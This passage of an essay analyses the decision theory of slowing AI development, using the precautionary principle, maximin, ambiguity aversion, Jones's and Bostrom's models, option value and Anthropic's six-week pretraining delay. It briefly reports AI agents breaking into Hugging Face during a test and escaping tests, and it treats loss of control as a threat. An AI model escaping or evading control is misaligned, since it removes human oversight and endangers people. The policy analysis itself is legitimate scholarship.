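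Another reply is that slowing AI only delays the gains. This is a good argument for the bill's temporary pause, but not for the permanent ban. Even so, if a new cancer drug arrives two years late, a healthy twenty-year-old loses very little, but somebody who already has cancer may die before it arrives. Gardiner's condition doesn't specify whose attitude to the gains counts, and a government can't assume that everybody shares the attitude of healthy people.

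The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. On his reading, even people who want the gains very much "care little" for them if no gain could make up for the worst outcome. At least one supporter of the bill seems to think this way. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games".

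Many people would agree that nothing could make up for human extinction. Taken literally, this means giving up any benefit, however large, to avoid any realistic chance of extinction, however small. The New Yorker who won't fly makes the same kind of choice with lower stakes. Only the minimum probability would then keep the rule from making absurd demands, and it is too imprecise to rely on for that.

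Past predictions about gains are another reason for care, and people find it easier to care little about gains that would mostly go to someone else. Gardiner thought his argument fitted genetically modified crops as well as climate change. Sunstein observes that the crop example now looks badly out of date, and that strict regulation could have kept a cheap source of food from very poor people.

### Sunstein's objection and his looser test

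Sunstein also objects that Gardiner's argument may be trivial. If people can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for a dollar, they should obviously pay it, and they don't need a special principle to see why. But governments mostly argue about expensive precautions, and for those the condition that people care little for what they give up usually isn't met.

The pace example supports the objection. If going slow gave up nothing when AI is safe, it would be at least as good in both cases, so any sensible rule would allow it. If it gave up 1 point instead of 20, the threshold for *p* would fall from 2.4% to about 0.12%, and ordinary expected utility would favour going slow on most experts' estimates. So people who care little for the gains hardly need maximin.

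The principle still has some use. Regulators have often disregarded dangers because nobody had proved them, and Gardiner's argument is a good answer to them when precautions require giving up little. It doesn't settle the cases where precautions require giving up a lot, and slowing AI is probably one of those.

Sunstein therefore proposes a looser test, in which a regulator considers how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often judge both, at least roughly, without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein wouldn't, because the loss is small and the possible gain is large. He would find maximin much more attractive if the worst case threatened lives and the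 gain were modest.

In the pace example, going slow avoids a loss of 800 points and gives up a gain of 20, so the test favours going slow. If fast AI were worth 1,000 points when safe, going slow would give up a gain of 920 points to avoid a loss of 800, and the test would no longer favour it.

Sunstein's test still depends partly on probabilities. Choosing whichever side has more at stake would amount to setting *p* at one half, as the principle of insufficient reason does, and Sunstein calls that principle arbitrary. He avoids this by relying on the test mainly when one side has far more at stake. But a ratio of 40 to 1 may not be enough. If *p* could be as low as 0.1%, going slow would be better at every probability in the range only if the loss avoided were more than 999 times the gain given up.

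He also points out that a society may face many unknown dangers at once. If it spends heavily on preventing every possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left for dangers that are less severe but 90% likely. A government that slows AI because it fears the worst case has to consider whether it would treat engineered pandemics the same way, and whether it could afford to.

Sunstein still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as one such case. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He was less favorable to the rule in *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020), where he called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he allowed for exceptions there too.

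He concludes that strong measures are *permitted*. He says he has not proved maximin to be either forbidden or optional for a rational person, and he asks regulators to keep the best cases in mind too, since new technologies may bring miracles. He does not specify which measures he has in mind for AI, and his argument could support mandatory safety tests as easily as a slower pace.

### Many small steps

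A precautionary principle applies only when a danger is serious and likely enough. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that this condition makes the principle easy to evade, because the dangers that worry people usually build up over time. One cigarette adds almost nothing to a smoker's risk of cancer, so a rule against serious risks never forbids her from smoking the next one.

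Suppose a government will stop any AI release that has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new release has a 0.1% chance. The rule allows every release, but the combined risk grows. If the risks are independent, the total chance of a catastrophe after *n* releases is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which exceeds 1% at the eleventh release and reaches about 9.5% at the hundredth.

Thoma concludes that the principle has to cover a series of choices over time, but this creates new opportunities to put off caution. If the limit is vague, no single release seems to cross it. People also tend to ignore risks they have already taken. After fifty releases without a disaster, the government has run a total risk of nearly 5%, but it may start counting again from zero.

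Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies the problem to AI. Each slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of extinction and may bring real benefits in medicine or public services. A regulator who considers each system alone will probably approve it, while one who considers the whole programme of building advanced AI would probably want to restrict it. The precautionary principle doesn't determine whether regulators should assess each system or the whole programme. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to assess the whole programme, given how they have handled climate change.

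She thinks the problem is even clearer when AI weakens society gradually. Before a financial crisis, banks can run down their reserves for years and still survive ordinary shocks by borrowing from one another, so nothing prompts stricter rules until the system is already fragile. If hospitals, armies and markets come to depend on AI in the same way, a government that waits for a warning accident may not get one in time.

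Expected utility handles small steps better than a threshold does, at least when the numbers are known, because a threshold treats every risk below it as if it were zero. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 points, and each release carries a 0.1% chance of one, which is an expected loss of 1 point. Under expected utility, a release that brings half a point of benefit isn't worth the risk even the first time, though the 1% rule would allow it. A release that brings 2 points is worth the risk each time, however many came before.

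Supporters of precaution can reply by writing the wider view into law. The Statement and the Sanders–Casar bill both take this view, covering a whole kind of AI rather than one release at a time. The bill's ban on precursor traits is meant to stop the series before its last step. Reason complains that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true, but any rule that stops an accumulating danger early has to restrict some steps that would have been harmless on their own.

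A government could also set a risk budget in advance. It might decide that all AI releases over the next twenty years may add up to at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, and deduct each release's estimated risk from that total. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but a clear limit is harder to exceed gradually than a vague one. The running total would also keep the government from forgetting the risks it had already taken.

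The budget is hard to apply because somebody has to measure how much of it each release uses. Countries can set carbon budgets because they can estimate emissions in tonnes. If the risk from one AI release could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a 1% budget might last for a hundred releases or for one. Counting every release at the top of its range would be cautious, but it could end AI development almost at once. Rival companies and countries would also have to agree on how to share the budget.

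Developers who used up their first risk budget without a disaster would probably ask for a larger one, arguing that their record proved the estimates too high. But a short record is weak evidence of that. If the true risk per release is either 0.1% or 0.01%, ten safe releases lower the odds of the higher figure by less than 1%, because such a run is very likely at either level of risk.

Vredenburgh suggests borrowing another tool from banking, the stress test, which central banks have used since the financial crisis to estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. A government could similarly test whether hospitals and payment systems would keep working if the AI they rely on failed. It could do this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and could repeat the test as dependence on AI grew. Stress tests would help less against a single system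 that escapes human control, because that danger may have little to do with how well hospitals and banks cope with a breakdown.

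## Can slowing AI be justified without ambiguity aversion?

A person can want to slow AI without disliking unknown odds or accepting a precautionary principle. She may be averse to risk, or expect to learn more about the danger and want to avoid committing too early. Ordinary expected utility theory allows for both motives, so ambiguity aversion isn't needed to explain whatever caution they justify.

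### Growing rich and staying alive

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, people choose how long to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma). Each doubling of consumption adds the same utility if γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling if γ is higher.

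Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. If another year of AI brings 10% growth at a 1% risk of death, it is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption, so it eventually reaches that limit and they should stop using AI.

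| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls to five times a year's consumption. Life is already worth more than that, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones made up both yearly risks. So when γ is 1, whether people should use the AI for forty years or not at all depends on a difference in risk of one percentage point, which nobody knows how to measure.

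In Jones's second model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt AI. He calculated the highest chance of extinction they should accept. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
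| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because Jones's utility function has a ceiling. The function is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's and death has a utility of 0. Life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, so a person would be risking 6 to gain at most 1. She should accept a risk of death of up to 1/7, or about 14%, if the alternative is to stay at today's level for ever. But ordinary growth would bring her half of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%. The value of a longer life has no such ceiling, because twice as many good years can be worth twice as much.

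Risk aversion can therefore justify much caution even when everyone knows the odds. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at 3%. With 10% growth and no gain in lifespan, that risk is acceptable if γ is 2 but not if γ is 3. Someone who expects AI to double lifespans could accept even the 25% chance that the median safety leader gave in 2026.

These figures apply to a choice between using AI and never using it, so they can't be used directly to set the pace of AI development. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

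### How much is safety worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

His main case has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Money can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He counts only people alive today.

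Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in the face of a death rate of about 0.3%, mostly by limiting economic activity. Slowing AI development could also trade output for safety, but only if the extra time reduces the danger about as well as spending does in his model. If spending were a fifth as effective as he assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero.

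Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of the runs. The best level in each run was calculated as if that run's values were known, so the average is not a recommendation for a government that doesn't know which values are closest to the truth.

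### Choices that are hard to undo

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a planner who must decide whether to develop a natural area now or wait, when development can't be undone. Even if development looks slightly better on average, she may do well to wait if she expects to learn how valuable the area is, because she can then preserve it if it turns out to be precious. Economists call this advantage of waiting option value. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither argument assumes that the planner is averse to risk or ambiguity.

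AI partly fits this pattern. A government can end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall a system that has escaped human control.

The pace example gives a rough idea of what waiting is worth. Suppose again that someone gives a weight of 0.85 to *p* being 0.1% and 0.15 to its being 10%, and that she is neutral about ambiguity. Going fast now is worth 82.6 to her. If she first learned which figure was right, she would go fast at 0.1%, which is worth 98.9, and slow at 10%, which is worth 52. Waiting and then choosing is worth

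0.85 × 98.9 + 0.15 × 52 = 91.9

before she subtracts the cost of the delay. A delay that settles the question is therefore worth up to 9.3 points to her. That is the 15% chance that she changes her mind, multiplied by the 62 points she gains by changing it.

If the delay has only a one-in-five chance of settling the question, it is worth under 2 points. Suppose the only harm from delay is that it postpones the results, and that each year of postponement reduces their value by 3%. She should then be willing to wait up to about three and a half years if the delay is certain to settle the question, but only about nine months if the chance is one in five.

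Her average *p* is about 1.6%. Someone *certain* that *p* was 1.6% would go fast too, but would gain nothing by waiting, because she would have nothing to learn about *p*. So unknown odds can be a reason to delay even for someone who doesn't dislike them, provided she learns something from the delay.

Ambiguity aversion adds to this reason. For someone with the strong aversion of 0.02 from the smooth model, the best immediate choice is to go slow, which has a certainty equivalent of 74.5. Waiting and then choosing has a certainty equivalent of 88.4. Waiting for an answer is therefore worth about 14 points to her, and about two-thirds of that, 9.3 points, would remain if she stopped disliking ambiguity. If waiting could teach her nothing, her dislike of ambiguity would be her only reason for not going fast. Some ambiguity-averse people, however, would refuse free information.

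Learning also has no value to someone who can't act on it. If competition would keep AI moving fast whatever the evidence, the outcome would be worth 82.6 whether or not we learned the answer. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools for this don't exist yet. Such tools could be worth building for their option value, even if nobody ever used them.

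### Does expecting to learn call for more caution now?

Arrow and Fisher's planner chooses between keeping an option and destroying it. But many dangers build up gradually, and when they do, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to take *fewer* precautions now.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich worked out the condition in 2000. In their model, consumption adds to a stock of something that may prove harmful, as burning coal adds to the carbon dioxide in the air, and scientists will later discover how harmful it is. People who expect that discovery can cut back later if the news is bad, which is a reason to consume more today. But consuming less today would keep the stock smaller and leave them better able to respond to the news.

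For a broad family of utility functions, the second consideration outweighs the first only if a person's *prudence* is more than twice her risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more she saves when her future becomes riskier. With the utility functions that Jones uses, prudence is proportional to γ + 1 and risk aversion to γ. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, which means γ must be less than 1.

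This result makes the two arguments harder to combine. With a γ of 2 or 3, people in Jones's models refuse all but a small risk of extinction, unless AI lengthens their lives. In the model of Gollier and his colleagues, the same γ means that expecting to learn justifies less prevention today. But the models describe different dangers. Gollier and his colleagues assume that people survive to adjust their behaviour, and they found an additional reason for caution when people may later want to remove some of the stock but can't. Their condition is most relevant to harms from AI that grow with its use, such as the loss of jobs, while Arrow and Fisher's argument fits a single step that might be fatal.

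### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied the idea of irreversibility to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes the industries that adopt it more productive but may also cause a disaster, after which some of those industries can't return to the old technology. As the years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Companies that don't bear the full damage adopt the technology too quickly.

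In that model, learning comes with the passage of time. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people mostly discover what is wrong with a technology by using it, so a government that slows AI may also slow its own learning. Gans found that if regulators learn from use, it is generally better to adopt AI sooner, so that people discover harms while they can still respond. The argument is stronger if they can withdraw the technology afterwards.

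Gans's reply is convincing for harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, where a company can learn from what happens to the first victims and correct its product. It is much weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Developers can also test a system before releasing it for general use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so researchers learned about the danger from an existing system without waiting for customers to discover it. Developers may have to build more capable systems to learn about them, but they don't have to release them immediately.

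### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for ageing, a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years.

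Suppose people must choose between launching superintelligence now, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, and never launching it. Launching gives them a longer expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch it later, after safety research has lowered the risk. But while they wait, about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains every year. After one year the chance of surviving the launch has risen from 80% to 82%, an improvement of 2.5%, which only just makes up for the deaths. The best delay is therefore short. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these best delays, before any allowance for people caring less about the distant future:

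| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A high risk is not enough to justify a delay. If research achieves almost nothing, people who wait face nearly the same danger later, and many die in the meantime. If it is very fast, they don't need to wait long.

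Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system they can study directly. In one scenario, they already have such a system, and it carries a 20% risk. Research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate falls to 5%. Under many of his assumptions, building the system quickly and then pausing before using it widely is better than slowing every stage of development equally.

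He also considers developers who don't know the risk. They give equal weight to seven possible values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. They then run repeated safety tests, which are more likely to fail the higher the risk is. Their best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. Compared with having no tests, testing lengthened the average wait in four of his eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four. Better evidence is therefore valuable, but it isn't always a reason to go more slowly. The equal weights again apply the principle of insufficient reason, and someone who started with much lower estimates of the risk would usually launch sooner.

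The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for "AI accelerationism", which he finds abhorrent. The description is only partly fair, since the table includes delays of several years. But Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. He deliberately leaves out future generations, and notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best for someone who includes them. Jones similarly found that the risk people should accept for infinite wealth falls towards zero as they give more weight to the future. But when he added longer lives, the acceptable risk rose above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

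### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. This condition makes the delay more like Bostrom's plan, in which the launch depends on the tests, than like a fixed pause.

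Amodei hopes to reduce the danger of AI as well as learn how large it is. He argues that careful developers can make the risk very small, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In the pace example, waiting only reveals *p*. Waiting would be worth more if it also lowered *p*, because each percentage point off *p* adds 11 points to the value of going fast.

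The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time the delay gained. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The gain is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's other research continues during that time.

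Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this would have a larger effect if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait falls well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

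A delay of two or three days can still be worthwhile because it loses so little. In the pace example, postponing the results by two and a half days at 3% a year loses about 0.02 points. Settling the question is worth 9.3 points, so the delay is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 500 chance of settling it. Adding Bostrom's 2.5% of deaths a year to the loss raises the required chance to about 1 in 300. These figures assume that the delay postpones AI's benefits and dangers by the same amount of time, and they ignore what Anthropic might lose to its competitors.

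But if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, safety researchers gain only that much time, so the main gain has to come from training the next model with better security and methods, or from moving people to safety work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could lower the danger more than the delay does, and it would count as spending in Jones's sense. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, an ambiguity-neutral person has good reason to support the six-week pause, but would need much stronger evidence about what the time would achieve before supporting a delay of years.

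## Does precaution also forbid slowing down?

Delaying AI for years could also cause harm. Patients would wait longer for new treatments, and a less careful developer might take the lead. Nobody knows how likely the worst of these harms is either, so a principle of avoiding uncertain dangers seems to count against slowing AI as well as against developing it quickly.

### Risks on all sides

Sunstein (2005) argues in *Laws of Fear* that the precautionary principle in its strongest forms is incoherent because there are risks on all sides, so the principle "forbids the very steps that it requires". Sunstein (2003) makes the case at greater length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, where he takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.

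A precaution can do harm by blocking something useful. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A precaution can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which adds to global warming. During a dispute over stricter limits on arsenic in American drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could close local water companies and leave people digging wells with even more arsenic. A regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could not set the stricter limit or keep the old one.

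The objection doesn't apply to the mild version of the principle, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Sunstein calls that version sensible and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence restrictions.

The strong version forbids everything, yet people think it gives guidance. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Behind the Precautionary Principle* that it guides only those who "wear blinders" and look at some of the dangers. For example, people mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so they give little weight to cures that nobody has discovered yet. Someone who talks about losing control of AI but never about delayed cures is being selective, and so is someone who talks about China but never about losing control.

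### What a delay could do

The most predictable harm from delay is that treatments arrive later, and the longer the delay lasts, the more people will die waiting for them. Some supporters of delay answer that withholding a benefit isn't the same as doing harm, since nobody would sue a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure. But a government that forbids the research is more like someone forcing a surgeon to stop operating. A precautionary principle that counted only the harms people cause, and not the benefits they block, would avoid Sunstein's objection by leaving out many of the deaths that delay would cause.

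The danger from a rival is less certain but could be much worse. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

AI might also prevent other catastrophes, for example by helping scientists design a vaccine before a new disease spreads. This is the hardest of the three dangers to assess, because AI could also help somebody create the disease. It isn't clear whether a delay would make a terrible pandemic more or less likely.

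### The pace example reversed

Suppose that slowing AI brings a probability *q* of a separate disaster, which would subtract 600 points whether or not AI is dangerous. Nobody knows *q*, but it could be anything from 0 to 30%. As before, *p* could be anything from 0.1% to 20%. Going slow is now worth

80 − 280*p* − 600*q*

and going fast is still worth 100 − 1,100*p*. The lowest value of going slow used to be 24. If *q* is 30%, it falls by 180 to −156, which is below the −120 for going fast. Maxmin expected utility therefore switches sides and favours going fast. The switch comes when the upper limit of *q* passes 24%, because 24% of 600 is 144, the gap between 24 and −120.

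The other rules switch at different points, or not at all:

| Rule | Favours going fast once the upper limit of *q* passes |
|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 24% |
| Equal weight on lowest and highest expected utility | 20.8% |
| Minimax regret | 20.8% |
| Maximin | (never: −800 against −1,000) |

All of these rules still select a pace, however bad both look. Only rules that prohibit options outright can lead to paralysis. A government that refused every policy whose expected value could fall below zero, for example, would have to reject both paces. But avoiding paralysis doesn't justify slowing. A person who dislikes ambiguity has a reason to go fast, because the slow pace now has the lower worst-case expected value.

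Late treatments don't belong in the 600 points, because the example already subtracts 20 points for them from the slow pace when AI is safe. *q* is only the probability of disaster that slowing down *adds*. If a rival has a 20% chance of causing a disaster anyway and a slowdown raises that to 30%, *q* is 10%.

The danger from a careless rival also depends on *p*. If a rival's AI can cause a disaster only when AI is dangerous, the 600 points can be lost only in that case. Let *r* be the chance of such a disaster when AI is dangerous. Going slow is then worth 80 − 280*p* − 600*rp*, which is 24 − 120*r* when *p* is 20%. If the disaster were certain whenever AI is dangerous, going slow would be worth −96, which still beats −120. Even then, the disaster would have to subtract more than 720 points to reverse the choice.

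Some dangers of slowing down, by contrast, could arise whether or not AI itself is dangerous. A rival could use obedient AI to dominate other countries, or a pandemic could occur that faster AI would have prevented. The precautionary argument against slowing down depends mainly on dangers like these.

### Comparing the two worst cases

Steel answers the paralysis objection by requiring consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also forbid it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version from Steel's book under which people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. This version applies to fast AI development, because researchers can explain how people might lose control of AI. It probably also applies to a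 slowdown by one country, because it is easy to explain how a hostile rival might gain a decisive military advantage.

A version that demanded stronger evidence might restrict one and permit the other, but it is hard to find a standard that clearly separates them. AI agents have already escaped from tests, and countries have already raced for decisive weapons, but the final catastrophe is speculative in both cases. An agreement among all the leading developers to slow down together would do better, because it would remove much of the danger from rivals. Steel's requirement is therefore more useful for choosing how to slow down than for choosing whether to.

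Steel also wants precautions to be proportionate, which for him includes choosing the least costly one. Munthe (2019), a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, objects in *The Black Hole Challenge* that this leaves open what level of protection to aim for. He thinks any defence of precaution has to say how high a "price of precaution" people should accept. This price includes money, lost benefits and the new risks people create by being careful.

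One of his proposals is that people should give up much more for the sake of caution if some option is good enough, because they can then avoid the riskier options and still have something acceptable. Suppose a policy in the pace example is good enough if its expected value can't fall below zero. Without the separate disaster, going slow qualifies because its minimum expected value is 24. With the disaster, it still qualifies if *q* is at most 4%. Above 4%, neither pace is good enough, so the proposal no longer helps people choose between them, though it does give them a reason to look for a third policy.

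The remaining reply is to compare how bad and how plausible the two worst cases are. Extinction is worse than domination by a rival, which people would survive and might eventually overthrow. Someone can also find a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe plausible and still doubt that slowing down would *add* 24 percentage points to the chance of another disaster more than half as bad. The size of the increase depends on who slows down and for how long. A six-week delay at one company could hardly add that much, but a ten-year halt in one country might.

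This comparison reintroduces rough probabilities and will not persuade everyone, but it is better than counting a danger on one side and ignoring it on the other. The paralysis objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify slowing AI.

### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in 2006 and offered a proof that the precautionary principle can't be a rational rule for choosing between actions. Boyer-Kassem sets out its four conditions, which in plain words are:

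1. **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. Negligible chances don't count.
2. **Trade-offs.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. **Dominance.** Never prefer an option to one that is at least as good whatever happens.
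4. **Order.** Rank all the options, without going round in circles.

Peterson proved that nobody's preferences can meet all four conditions. The conflict is mainly between the first two. Suppose one AI policy brings cures sooner, and another brings them later but with a smaller chance of extinction. The trade-off condition implies that some reduction in that chance exactly compensates for the delay, so a person should be indifferent between the policies. But the precautionary condition requires her to prefer the safer one. Peterson kept the other three conditions and gave up precaution as a guide to action, though he allowed that it might still guide what people believe.

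Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects its conditions. He objects first that they assume a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many supporters of precaution care most about harms that nobody has thought of. This objection does little to help the case for precaution about AI, because people have already thought of the catastrophes they argue about.

His second objection is that a believer in precaution would never accept the trade-off condition, because she thinks some outcomes are so bad that no benefit makes up for a greater chance of them. This shows that her view is consistent, but not that it is attractive. A traveller who refuses all such trade-offs has to turn down the job in Chicago. And when both fast and slow development could end in catastrophe, the believer can't choose between them by refusing to trade catastrophes for benefits.

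Boyer-Kassem's best objection is that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant with two repair plans. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first plan kills the repair team in one scenario, which has a probability of 10%, while the second kills them in eight different scenarios, each with a probability of 4%. Peterson's condition favours the second plan because 4% is lower than 10%, even though that plan has a 32% chance of killing the team. Anyone who cared about precaution would choose the first.

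People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Loss of control may be the most likely catastrophe if development is fast, while slowing down might bring several less likely ones, such as a war, domination by a rival or a preventable pandemic. The total probability of catastrophe at each pace matters more than the probability of the most likely one, and going fast could also end in misuse or war.

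Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule would be coherent if it took account of the probability and severity of every fatal outcome, but he doesn't prove that the precautionary principle is coherent. Maxmin expected utility already takes account of these for a given range of probabilities, and it avoids Peterson's contradiction by dropping his strict precautionary condition. Under maxmin expected utility, a large enough benefit can make up for a greater chance of disaster.

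### Too many catastrophes to prevent

Precautions also compete with one another for money. Sunstein warned that if a society follows maximin and faces many possible catastrophes, it may have no money left for less severe but more likely hazards.

In Jones's main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output on reducing a single 1% risk of extinction. A society that found six such risks, and treated each as if it were the only one, would have about 5% of its output left for everything else. A sensible planner would spend less on each risk as people became poorer, but to do that she has to consider all the risks together.

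Munthe thinks even one danger could swallow the whole budget of money and time like a black hole, because an outcome as bad as extinction always seems to justify a little more research before anyone goes ahead. He compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live religiously because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Häggström replies that the probabilities behind extinction scenarios have better support than those behind damnation, and that people who worry about extinction ask only for moderate efforts. Munthe answers that they still need to explain why they would stop at moderate efforts if the stakes are as high as they claim.

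Maxmin expected utility partly answers this question, because it multiplies each loss by a probability. Suppose a society can remove only one of two hazards. The first would cause a loss of 1,000 points and has at most a 1% chance of happening. The second would cause a loss of 100 points and has a 90% chance. The highest expected loss is 10 points from the first and 90 from the second, so the rule favours removing the second, whereas maximin favours removing the first.

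But if the first hazard's probability could be as high as 20%, its expected loss could be as high as 200 points, and it comes first under maxmin expected utility too. The ranking again depends on the upper limit of the probability. Someone who assigns high upper limits to AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war alike still won't have enough money to guard fully against all three.

Unlike most precautions, slowing AI requires little government spending. Its main drawbacks are lost economic growth and delayed discoveries. A government can therefore slow AI and stockpile vaccines in the same year, but in the longer run the lost growth would leave society able to afford fewer vaccines.

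### Which option is the default?

The researcher Matthew Barnett questions why delay should be the default, as many people feel it should, when the reasons on both sides are uncertain. Supporters of delay say AI might develop worse values than ours. Barnett replies that it might also develop better ones, and that without evidence either way we have as much reason to speed up as to slow down. He argues that even if AIs replaced humanity, they could carry on civilisation and might have lives as valuable as ours. He agrees that this would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But he thinks those people should focus on more concrete effects, such as earlier cures, and should favour going faster if they consider the risk of extinction fairly low, for example below 15%.

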